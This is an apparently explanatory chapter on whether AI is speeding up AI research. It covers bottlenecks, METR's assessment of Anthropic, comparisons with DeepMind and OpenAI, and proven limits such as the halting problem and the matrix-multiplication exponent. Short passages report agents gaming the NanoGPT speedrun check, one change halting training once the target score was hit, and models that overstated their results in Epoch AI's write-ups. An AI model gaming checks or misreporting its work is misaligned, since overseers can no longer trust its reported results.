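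Sceptics answer that the company's best model improves as well, so the number of experiments near that model's level stays the same. Forethought replies that for ten years training runs have grown much faster than the world's computing power. The number of such experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is a good reason to doubt that only the largest experiments count, but it's weaker evidence about what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total computing power for experiments grew enormously over the same years.

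If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the chips needed for one full-size experiment can run a thousand small ones. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that small tests don't reliably predict full-size results for some of the most valuable ideas. But researchers can run each test at several small sizes and see whether the benefit grows. The Transformer's advantage showed up this way in very small models.

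**Better-chosen experiments.** Suppose one experiment in ten teaches a team something useful. If better judgement raises this to one in five, the team learns twice as much from the same chips, and stopping hopeless runs early saves computing time as well. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, and their median guess was six times. Better choice has a limit too, since even perfect judgement could make at most ten times as many experiments useful in this example.

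Forethought also questions the use of figures from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which would cap the gain from unlimited AI labour at a factor of five or six. But in such studies the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, and the added labour was more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Forethought's best guess for σ in AI research is between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of chips would matter little at first but a great deal after labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

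The article gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. The estimate is tentative, but the objections behind it are sound. The manufacturing figures don't establish a low limit for AI research, and no one has made a comparable measurement in AI research.

### Data

A model can't learn a skill from data that doesn't show it. To find out how much past progress came from data, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models using combinations of seven training recipes and seven public datasets, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also raises the possibility that most software progress has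 been progress in data quality.

Most of the datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and more careful selection can only help so much. That would be a serious constraint if the result held for the largest models. It may not, because large models have more capacity than small ones to absorb bad data and still learn from the rest. Patel and Han also point out that the recipes made very large training runs possible, which their measure doesn't capture.

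Forethought's 2026 article identifies two further problems that would appear during an intelligence explosion. Companies now pay professionals to record how they work, and they build training exercises from software that people wrote. An AI that is better than those professionals needs better examples than they can provide, and has to produce them itself. New methods also arrive without the millions of tutorials and programs that current models learned the old ones from, so an AI might invent a replacement for the Transformer and be bad at using it at first.

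AI systems could relax these constraints by thinking longer to produce better examples, practising on problems with checkable answers, or finding ways to learn from fewer examples. Automated researchers could also do much of the work on datasets, which consists of trying a selection and measuring the result. Forethought therefore expects data problems to delay acceleration, probably no more than doubling the total time, but not to end it. If rounds would have taken 8, 4 and 2 months, a constant 50 percent delay makes them 12, 6 and 3, so they still get shorter. The argument depends on the percentage staying constant. If data problems added nothing to the first round, doubled the second and quadrupled the third, every round would take 8 months.

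Training AI to do work outside AI research requires data specific to that work. Forethought calculates that 1,000 people in one occupation could record about 300 years of experience in four months. But their employers might refuse to share the data, since it may give them an advantage over competitors.

### Judgement and the low-hanging apples

Research also depends on deciding which questions are worth asking. If AI does this badly, people have to stay involved in every project, and their time limits progress. This constraint seems to be loosening. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. But a model that is good at choosing between options can still rarely think of new ones.

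Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&amp;D*, show what happens when agents can make only some kinds of improvement. They compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. In slightly different notation, their equation is

share of apples left = h × e^(−pP − mM) + (1 − h) × e^(−pP)

Here h is the share of apples the robot can reach, P and M are spending on people and machines, and p and m are the rates at which each finds apples. Suppose the robot can reach 40 percent of the apples and searches ten times as fast as people per dollar (h = 0.4, p = 0.1 and m = 1 per $1,000).

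| Spending | Picked by agents alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 40% | 63% |

An agent and a person do about equally well with a budget of $5,000, but spending a second $5,000 yields almost nothing more from the agent, while people gather another 24 percent of the apples. The most efficient plan is to spend about $1,800 on agents and everything after that on people. In this model, each new generation of AI brings a burst of progress, after which people continue at their old rate until a more capable agent arrives.

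METR (2026) tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to under 2. Based partly on interviews with them, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. It then had six AI models work on the contest's code, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. Opus 4.8 was better value than people up to a budget of about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to about $2,300.

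These budgets depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people could gain 1 percent for $1,000, both budgets would fall below $200. The agents also started from code that already contained some improvements by AI, so they had fewer easy ones left to find. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures, and it fits other reports. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy set an agent to work on a small model. It tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, for an 11 percent gain. Most of the changes adjusted settings. By contrast, Muon, a new training method that people developed on NanoGPT, cut training time by 21 percent on its own and has since spread to much larger models.

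These results describe the models of early and mid-2026, and a more capable model can find improvements that these could not. Whether this becomes self-sustaining depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current models can find. If each gain in capability lets agents find enough improvements to produce a larger gain in the next agent, they can keep improving without people. If there are few such improvements, they stop until people find something new.

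### Verification

Every proposed improvement needs a test, and AI can propose changes much faster than chips can test them. Changes to NanoGPT are easy to test because a full training run takes less than two minutes. Even so, experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of METR's runs, partly because the agents used their chips wastefully. When METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 more times, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which showed that they had been luck.

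The contest's maintainer then reviewed what was left, and would have accepted only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes fitted the contest's exact target too closely, and spotting this took an expert's time as well as computing power. One change stopped training as soon as the model reached the required score.

Small gains are especially expensive to confirm, because detecting a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many runs. The benefit of a change to pretraining may show up only in a run that costs millions of dollars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making finished models run faster, and least with new model designs.

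Small tests that reliably predict the results of large training runs would relax this constraint most. More stable training would help too, because results would vary less between runs and fewer runs would need repeating. AI reviewers can catch faults visible in the code, but they can't tell how a large model will turn out before someone trains it.

### How money and chips loosen a constraint

Revenue from more capable AI can pay for chips, data and test runs. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the strength of the research loop at 0.56, and add the strength of this revenue feedback to it. Nobody has measured the revenue feedback, but it would have to supply the other 0.44 for the total to reach the threshold of 1.

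The money takes time to have an effect. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and AI companies' revenue about threefold, though investors still fund much of the spending. In the example with σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort. A year later, with 3.3 times as many chips, the limit would be 6.6 times the original level. Better chip designs can raise it further, as long as physics allows.

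Construction can also fall behind. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI companies' spending keeps growing much faster than the economy, investors will eventually be unable to fund it.

### How to find the binding constraint

An AI company, or an auditor with access to one, could look for the input that holds progress back as follows:

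1. Choose a measure of progress that is hard to game, such as the computation needed to reach a fixed score on new tasks.
2. Record where projects spend their time. If a fraction f of the work has kept its old speed and nothing can replace it, progress can't rise more than 1/f times.
3. Record where the money goes. If the company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget is roughly its elasticity, so an input with a 60 percent share matters about three times as much at the margin as one with 20 percent.
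4. Double one input at a time and measure the change in progress. Then double two together.
5. Repeat the exercise after any large change, because relieving one shortage exposes the next.

The fourth step is the most informative and the most expensive. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. As a cheaper version, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

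Suppose the answers are 1.2 times for doubling labour, 1.5 for doubling compute and 1.9 for doubling both. Compute is then the tighter constraint, because doubling it helps more. The separate gains multiply to 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8, which is less than the joint gain of 1.9. This means σ in the substitution formula is below 1, so extra labour alone would eventually stop helping. If the separate gains had multiplied to more than the joint gain, σ would be above 1. But the difference between 1.8 and 1.9 is well within the error of a manager's guess. A company that wants to know what a thousandfold increase in AI labour would do should therefore give some teams ten or a hundred times as much labour and keep their chips fixed.

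## Measuring the speed-up inside AI companies

Published evidence about the pace of AI research rarely comes from controlled experiments like that one. Companies mostly release figures they already collect, such as how much of their code a model writes. Outsiders want to know how much faster a company improves its models because it uses AI. Counts of code are the weakest evidence of this. Counts of finished tasks are better, and tests of research judgement are better still. The pace of the whole laboratory matters most, but many things besides AI affect it.

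### Code written

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat for four years before it began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. It climbed faster in 2026. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and appeared days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

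One reason is that a line of code may be worth less than before. According to METR's *Notes*, maintainers of the projects in SWE-bench would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass the benchmark's tests. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But if Anthropic would never have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of ordinary engineering.

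Coding is also only part of research. Suppose a researcher's output is

output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

where a is the share of working time that goes to coding. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises 8^a times. A researcher who spends a third of the time coding becomes twice as productive, and one who spends a fifth becomes 1.5 times as productive. If it now takes two lines to do what one line used to do, the true rise in code is fourfold, and the first researcher's gain drops to 1.6 times.

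METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same figure. Assuming that the quality and wordiness of the code had not changed, he found that coding agents alone produced a more than twofold gain per researcher under every standard economic model he tried. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

Even if Kwa is right, twice the output per researcher doesn't double a company's progress unless computing power for experiments keeps up. Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it.

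### Tasks finished

A company can also ask its staff how much more they get done with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

The phrase "four times as much" is ambiguous, and Ryan Greenblatt proposed an exact definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. AI speeds up staff fourfold if the company would be equally happy to keep its AI assistance or to lose all of it and have its technical employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models met this standard. By Amdahl's law, an engineer who spends half the day in meetings can't meet it, however fast the coding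 becomes.

Surveys also have ordinary weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Records of completed work avoid some of these problems. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent in May 2026. A session counted as a success if another copy of Claude judged that the agent had clearly done the job without needing correction. The tasks came from daily work, so the mix changed from month to month. The trend is probably real, since changes in the mix are unlikely to account for a 50-point rise, but the copy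 of Claude that judged the work may overlook the same mistakes as the copy that did it.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same test. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Since the task stays the same, this is good evidence that Claude has become much better at optimising code. It doesn't show that Anthropic's real training runs could become 52 times faster, because engineers have already tuned the code for those runs, which leaves far less room for improvement.

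### Research judgement

Research also involves deciding what to try. Anthropic tested this using 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then chose the better of Claude's suggestion and the researcher's. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time, but this doesn't show that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human choice was poor. The improvement over Claude Opus 4.5, which won 51 percent of the time on the same moments, is more informative.

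In another test, Anthropic's agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant that it did as well as when people train it on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, so part of the agents' lead may have come from finding methods that suited the test.

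In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn tried to measure judgement separately from coding skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model being tested designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent always carried out the experiments. They compared the results with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the best models then were only about a quarter as efficient as the best human attempts.

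If this held for a company's real research, the company could get as much done as if it had 2.3 times as many chips, which would ease one of the tightest constraints on progress. But eight tasks are a small sample, and tasks have to be fairly short for experts to attempt them in a study. Choosing experiments for a question someone else has posed is also easier than finding a good question.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI gave models a harder problem, which was to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Each model had thousands of dollars to spend on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are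 weak evidence that they could invent one.

This is a demanding standard because the human method is one that worked, and few researchers who try to invent training methods succeed. A fairer comparison would give a person the same budget without telling them which direction had worked. The test also goes out of date once the method is published, because later models' training data includes descriptions of it, so Epoch AI would need a new unpublished method for each generation of models.

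*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) avoided this problem by using two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering. The researchers who had already answered the questions then assessed the agents' results and rejected both. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, and people who have already answered a question may be hard to satisfy with a different approach. Still, experts in a field decide which results others build on, so their rejection matters more than a failed benchmark.

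These tests are more consistent than their scores suggest. Models do best when someone else has supplied the question and a quick way to check the answer, and much worse when they have to find a new idea. But all the tests use few tasks, and the models in the two tests with discouraging results were several months old by December 2026. At the rate models improved on TasteVal, researchers would need to repeat such tests about every quarter.

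### METR's assessment of Anthropic

None of these tests shows how fast a company is progressing. The most detailed outside evidence on that so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark results, training compute, staff numbers and records of AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) explains that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

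METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the findings came out shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

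**The index.** The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It relies on item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In a standard form of the method,

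expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With s = 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. A model two units better scores 88 percent, and one four units better scores 98 percent. The next unit of capability adds only about one more percentage point. An index built from nearly solved benchmarks therefore has trouble measuring the best models, and Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in that state.

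Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it. If the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the slopes is 1.9.

| Calculation | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
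| The same models under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and not other sources of uncertainty such as the choice of models. The index also has no natural unit, so the distance between two scores depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions produced the range from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

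The drop to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Either way, 1.9 may not apply to the whole industry. METR's time horizon provides a rough check. Anthropic notes that the horizon's doubling time fell from about seven months to four, which is 1.75 times the earlier pace, though the longest tasks were already near the limit of what METR could measure.

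*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that data from the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku model had put the acceleration at about 1.7. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 and made a one-time jump less likely.

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, though this was a subjective guess. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

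Interviewees gave different accounts of the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed.

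Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that such information could speed up other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important finding for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

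The redactions make the assessment less trustworthy, but it is still worth considering because METR chose its own methods and could disclose that its conclusions depended on hidden evidence. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. So the public has an independent judgement about the overall pace but can't check most of the reasoning behind it.

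In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document was less certain, and one of its leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

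### What a doubled pace implies for researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted evidence, calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers if it has doubled the pace of the whole company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of it, and compute keeps growing as before. Algorithms must then improve three times as fast to double the total, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3 times.
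2. Algorithms come from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so holding the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough guess for October 2026 is about 10 times.

This is close to the 12-fold answer in the Slack polls and far above what Greenblatt had expected. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the polls were so informal and Cotra's estimate could be much higher or lower.

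The second step is the most doubtful. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year, so the company could probably afford more compute for experiments.

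Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If only labour rises above its old trend, it must rise 5.3-fold to make progress on algorithms 2.5 times as fast. If research compute rises by the same factor as labour, both need to rise only 2.5-fold. Compute then accounts for 45 percent of the speed-up and labour for 55 percent. If AI supplied 80 percent of labour's contribution, it would account for 44 percent of the total speed-up. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's share is below half.

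That conclusion is inferred from what a company has reason to do, not from a record of what Anthropic did. It also depends on the meaning of "due to AI". If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, then without AI it would have had neither the labour nor the chips, so both would be due to AI. That larger share is the one needed to estimate how Anthropic would have progressed without AI, while a regulator deciding whether to limit research compute needs Tadepalli's division.

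### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

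Anthropic counts the lines that Claude wrote, whereas DeepMind counts the changes that needed a person, so that last figure doesn't mean that DeepMind uses AI much less than Anthropic does. If a person gives one instruction and a model writes all the code, the change counts as AI-written by the first measure and human-steered by the second.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 29 November) quotes Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. His claim and the October finding could both be true, though they seem to conflict. Suppose ideas have become harder to find, and without AI a laboratory's progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 7. If AI keeps it at 10, the chart shows no acceleration even though AI supplies 30 percent of the progress. The company's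 newest models may also have benefited more from AI than those in the October data. Or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely, and an interview remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

OpenAI's figures, reported in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, measure how well the company's pretrained models predict its own code. METR used these data to calculate that prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026. Under standard scaling laws, we would expect the decline to slow. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, the first increase lowers it from 1 to 0.8 and the second only from 0.8 to 0.64. So OpenAI has clearly changed something important about how it trains models.

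But a sevenfold change in this measure doesn't mean that research sped up sevenfold, because models that predict text about equally well can differ greatly in capability, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 showed. The data also don't show what caused the fall in error. It could have come from AI systems doing research or from the backlog of human ideas that gw proposed.

The three companies' results therefore don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's index rose faster than before, DeepMind's did not, and OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply for reasons outsiders can't establish. But DeepMind's result and the figure of 1.4 for all developers together give good reason to doubt that AI had doubled the pace of the whole industry by October 2026. The companies could settle more of this by scoring all their models, including unreleased ones, on the same new tasks.

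### Working through one claimed speed-up

Suppose someone concludes from METR's assessment that AI has made Anthropic's progress twice as fast. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the index rose by 10 points a year in the earlier period and has risen by 19 points a year since October 2025.

The estimate depends on the baseline, which is Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic was unusually slow in that period and its normal pace was 12 points a year, the acceleration is 19/12, or about 1.6. If early AI tools were already helping, the comparison understates the speed-up, because a baseline of 10 points a year that included 1 point from AI would have been only 9 without it.

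With the 10-point baseline, the extra progress is 9 points a year. Using METR's figure of 80 percent, AI accounts for 7.2 of those points and other causes for 1.8. Without AI, the index would have risen by 11.8 points instead of 19, so AI made progress 19/11.8, or 1.6 times as fast. This is lower than 1.9 because hiring and other changes would have sped Anthropic up anyway. It is consistent with the company's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, since that statement compared its progress with a world without AI rather than with the past.

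The answer depends a good deal on the assumptions. The rows with 45 percent are based on Tadepalli's argument that much of the credit belongs to research compute.

| Acceleration | AI's share of the extra progress | Points a year without AI | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 45% | 12.2 | 1.15 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 10.8 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 45% | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 80% | 13.8 | 2.1 |

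All of these are above 1, and only the last reaches 2. The original claim fits the public evidence less well than the claim that AI has made Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks somewhere between slightly faster and twice as fast.

A growing share for AI is a sign of stronger feedback, but progress is accelerating only if the pace itself keeps rising. METR thought that other factors mattered a lot in late 2025 and that AI was the main cause a year later. Suppose AI's share of the extra 9 points rose from 40 to 80 percent while the total stayed the same. AI's contribution would have doubled, from 3.6 to 7.2 points a year, and the speed-up due to AI would have risen from 1.2 to 1.6. Yet Anthropic would be progressing no faster, because the other causes had faded. The test for self-sustaining acceleration is stricter still, requiring about 15 percent more research productivity per index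 point.

METR's main estimate can't show whether progress was still speeding up, because it fits one straight line to all the data after October 2025 and so assumes a constant pace. The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 when newer models were added to the data could mean that progress was still speeding up, or only that more data gave a better estimate of the same slope. Fitting a third line to models from 2027 could show which explanation is right. That would require benchmarks those models haven't already solved and a record of how much computing power Anthropic used for experiments in the meantime.

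## Testing a task for mathematical limits

Faster progress brings AI systems to a task's mathematical limit sooner but can't take them past it. Showing that a task has such a limit requires a proof that no method can exceed it, including methods nobody has thought of yet. A long run of failures isn't enough, because the next system may succeed.

A proof of a mathematical limit applies to an exactly defined task, which specifies what information the system gets, what it must produce, and how much time or computing power it may use. Changing any of these can change the limit. How much the limit matters depends on how far below it current systems are.

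### Problems no program can solve

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This is the halting problem. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a program H always gives the right answer.
2. Write a program D that takes any program P, uses H to find out whether P would stop when run on its own code, and then does the opposite. If the answer is "stops", D runs forever. If the answer is "runs forever", D stops.
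3. Run D on its own code. Whichever answer H gives about D, D does the other thing.
4. So H is wrong about D, and a program that is always right can't exist.

The argument doesn't depend on who wrote H or how clever they were, so it applies equally to a student's program and to any successor of a self-improving system.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do, such as whether they ever produce a wrong answer. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* lists it among the obstacles to self-improvement, because a system has to judge whether a rewritten version of itself is more intelligent. But the theorem rules out only a test that works for every program. It is easy to tell that a loop counting from 1 to 10 will stop, and Yampolskiy grants that programs designed with a specific goal in mind avoid the problem. A self-improving system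 only has to judge the rewrites it is considering, and it can discard any that it can't judge.

No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, but partial solutions can always be improved. A checker that answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know" and is never wrong must leave some programs undecided, but someone can always write another checker that settles a few more. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, made a similar point about Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that finds every regularity in its data but is impossible to compute exactly. Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations, and argued that this rules out any theorem showing that all learning machines must stop improving at some fixed level, though he called the argument suggestive, not conclusive. The halting problem is a good reason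 to reject a claim that AI will one day find every bug in every program, but AI could still find far more bugs than people do.

### The minimum cost of multiplying matrices

For many problems that programs can solve, the question is how much computation the solution takes. The best example is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Researchers have recently settled how fast the number of steps must grow as the matrices get larger, and training an AI model consists largely of such multiplications. The product of two matrices with n rows and n columns has n² entries. The schoolbook method needs n multiplications for each entry, or n³ in all.

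According to Quanta Magazine (2021), the mathematician Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that multiplying a pair of two-by-two grids takes at least eight multiplications. He found a way to do it with seven. Each entry of a two-by-two grid can itself be a grid, so every doubling of the grid's width n increases the number of multiplications by a factor of 7 instead of 8. For n = 1,024, which is ten doublings, Strassen's method takes about 282 million multiplications and the schoolbook method about 1.07 billion.

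The number of operations in Strassen's method grows roughly as n^2.81. Mathematicians write ω (omega) for the lowest exponent that any method can approach. They knew that ω was at least 2, because any method has to produce n² entries. The table combines the histories in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026).

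| Date | Exponent of the best method | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 2 |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 2 |
| Before September 2026 | 2.3712 | 2 |
| September 2026 | 2.258 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 2 |
| November 2026 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

An OpenAI model produced the last three results. Its October proof showed that methods with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, without constructing them. Pass then built them explicitly, using a trick for multiplying one polynomial, A, by many others:

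1. Take c + 1 polynomials, P₁, P₂ and so on. Instead of multiplying A by each of them, multiply it by the c differences P₁ − zP₂, P₂ − zP₃ and so on, where z is the polynomials' variable.
2. Shift the results and add them. The middle terms cancel, which leaves A × P₁ and, further along, a shifted copy of A × Pc₊₁. All the other products follow from these and the differences.
3. The sum has a gap between its two ends. Use the gap to hold part of one more product.

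The method gets c + 2 results, one of them partial, from c multiplications. Pass repeats this in many variables at once, and the small saving grows into a lower exponent. With c = 10, Pass's formula gives about 2.37, roughly what the older methods had reached after half a century. With c = 100 it gives 2.26, and the value approaches 2.25 as c increases.

In October, *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that the ingredients of OpenAI's method could not bring the matrix multiplication exponent below 9/4. The proof applied only to that method, so a different one might still have done better, just as OpenAI's had passed the point near 2.37 where earlier methods stalled.

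The November proof covers every method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines how it works. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, someone could use it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that checks whether a list contains repeats. Such networks have a proven minimum size, and the shrinking would take them below it, so no such algorithm exists. OpenAI wrote the proof of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside group's rebuild of the proof, which passed checks by two separate programs on 5 December.

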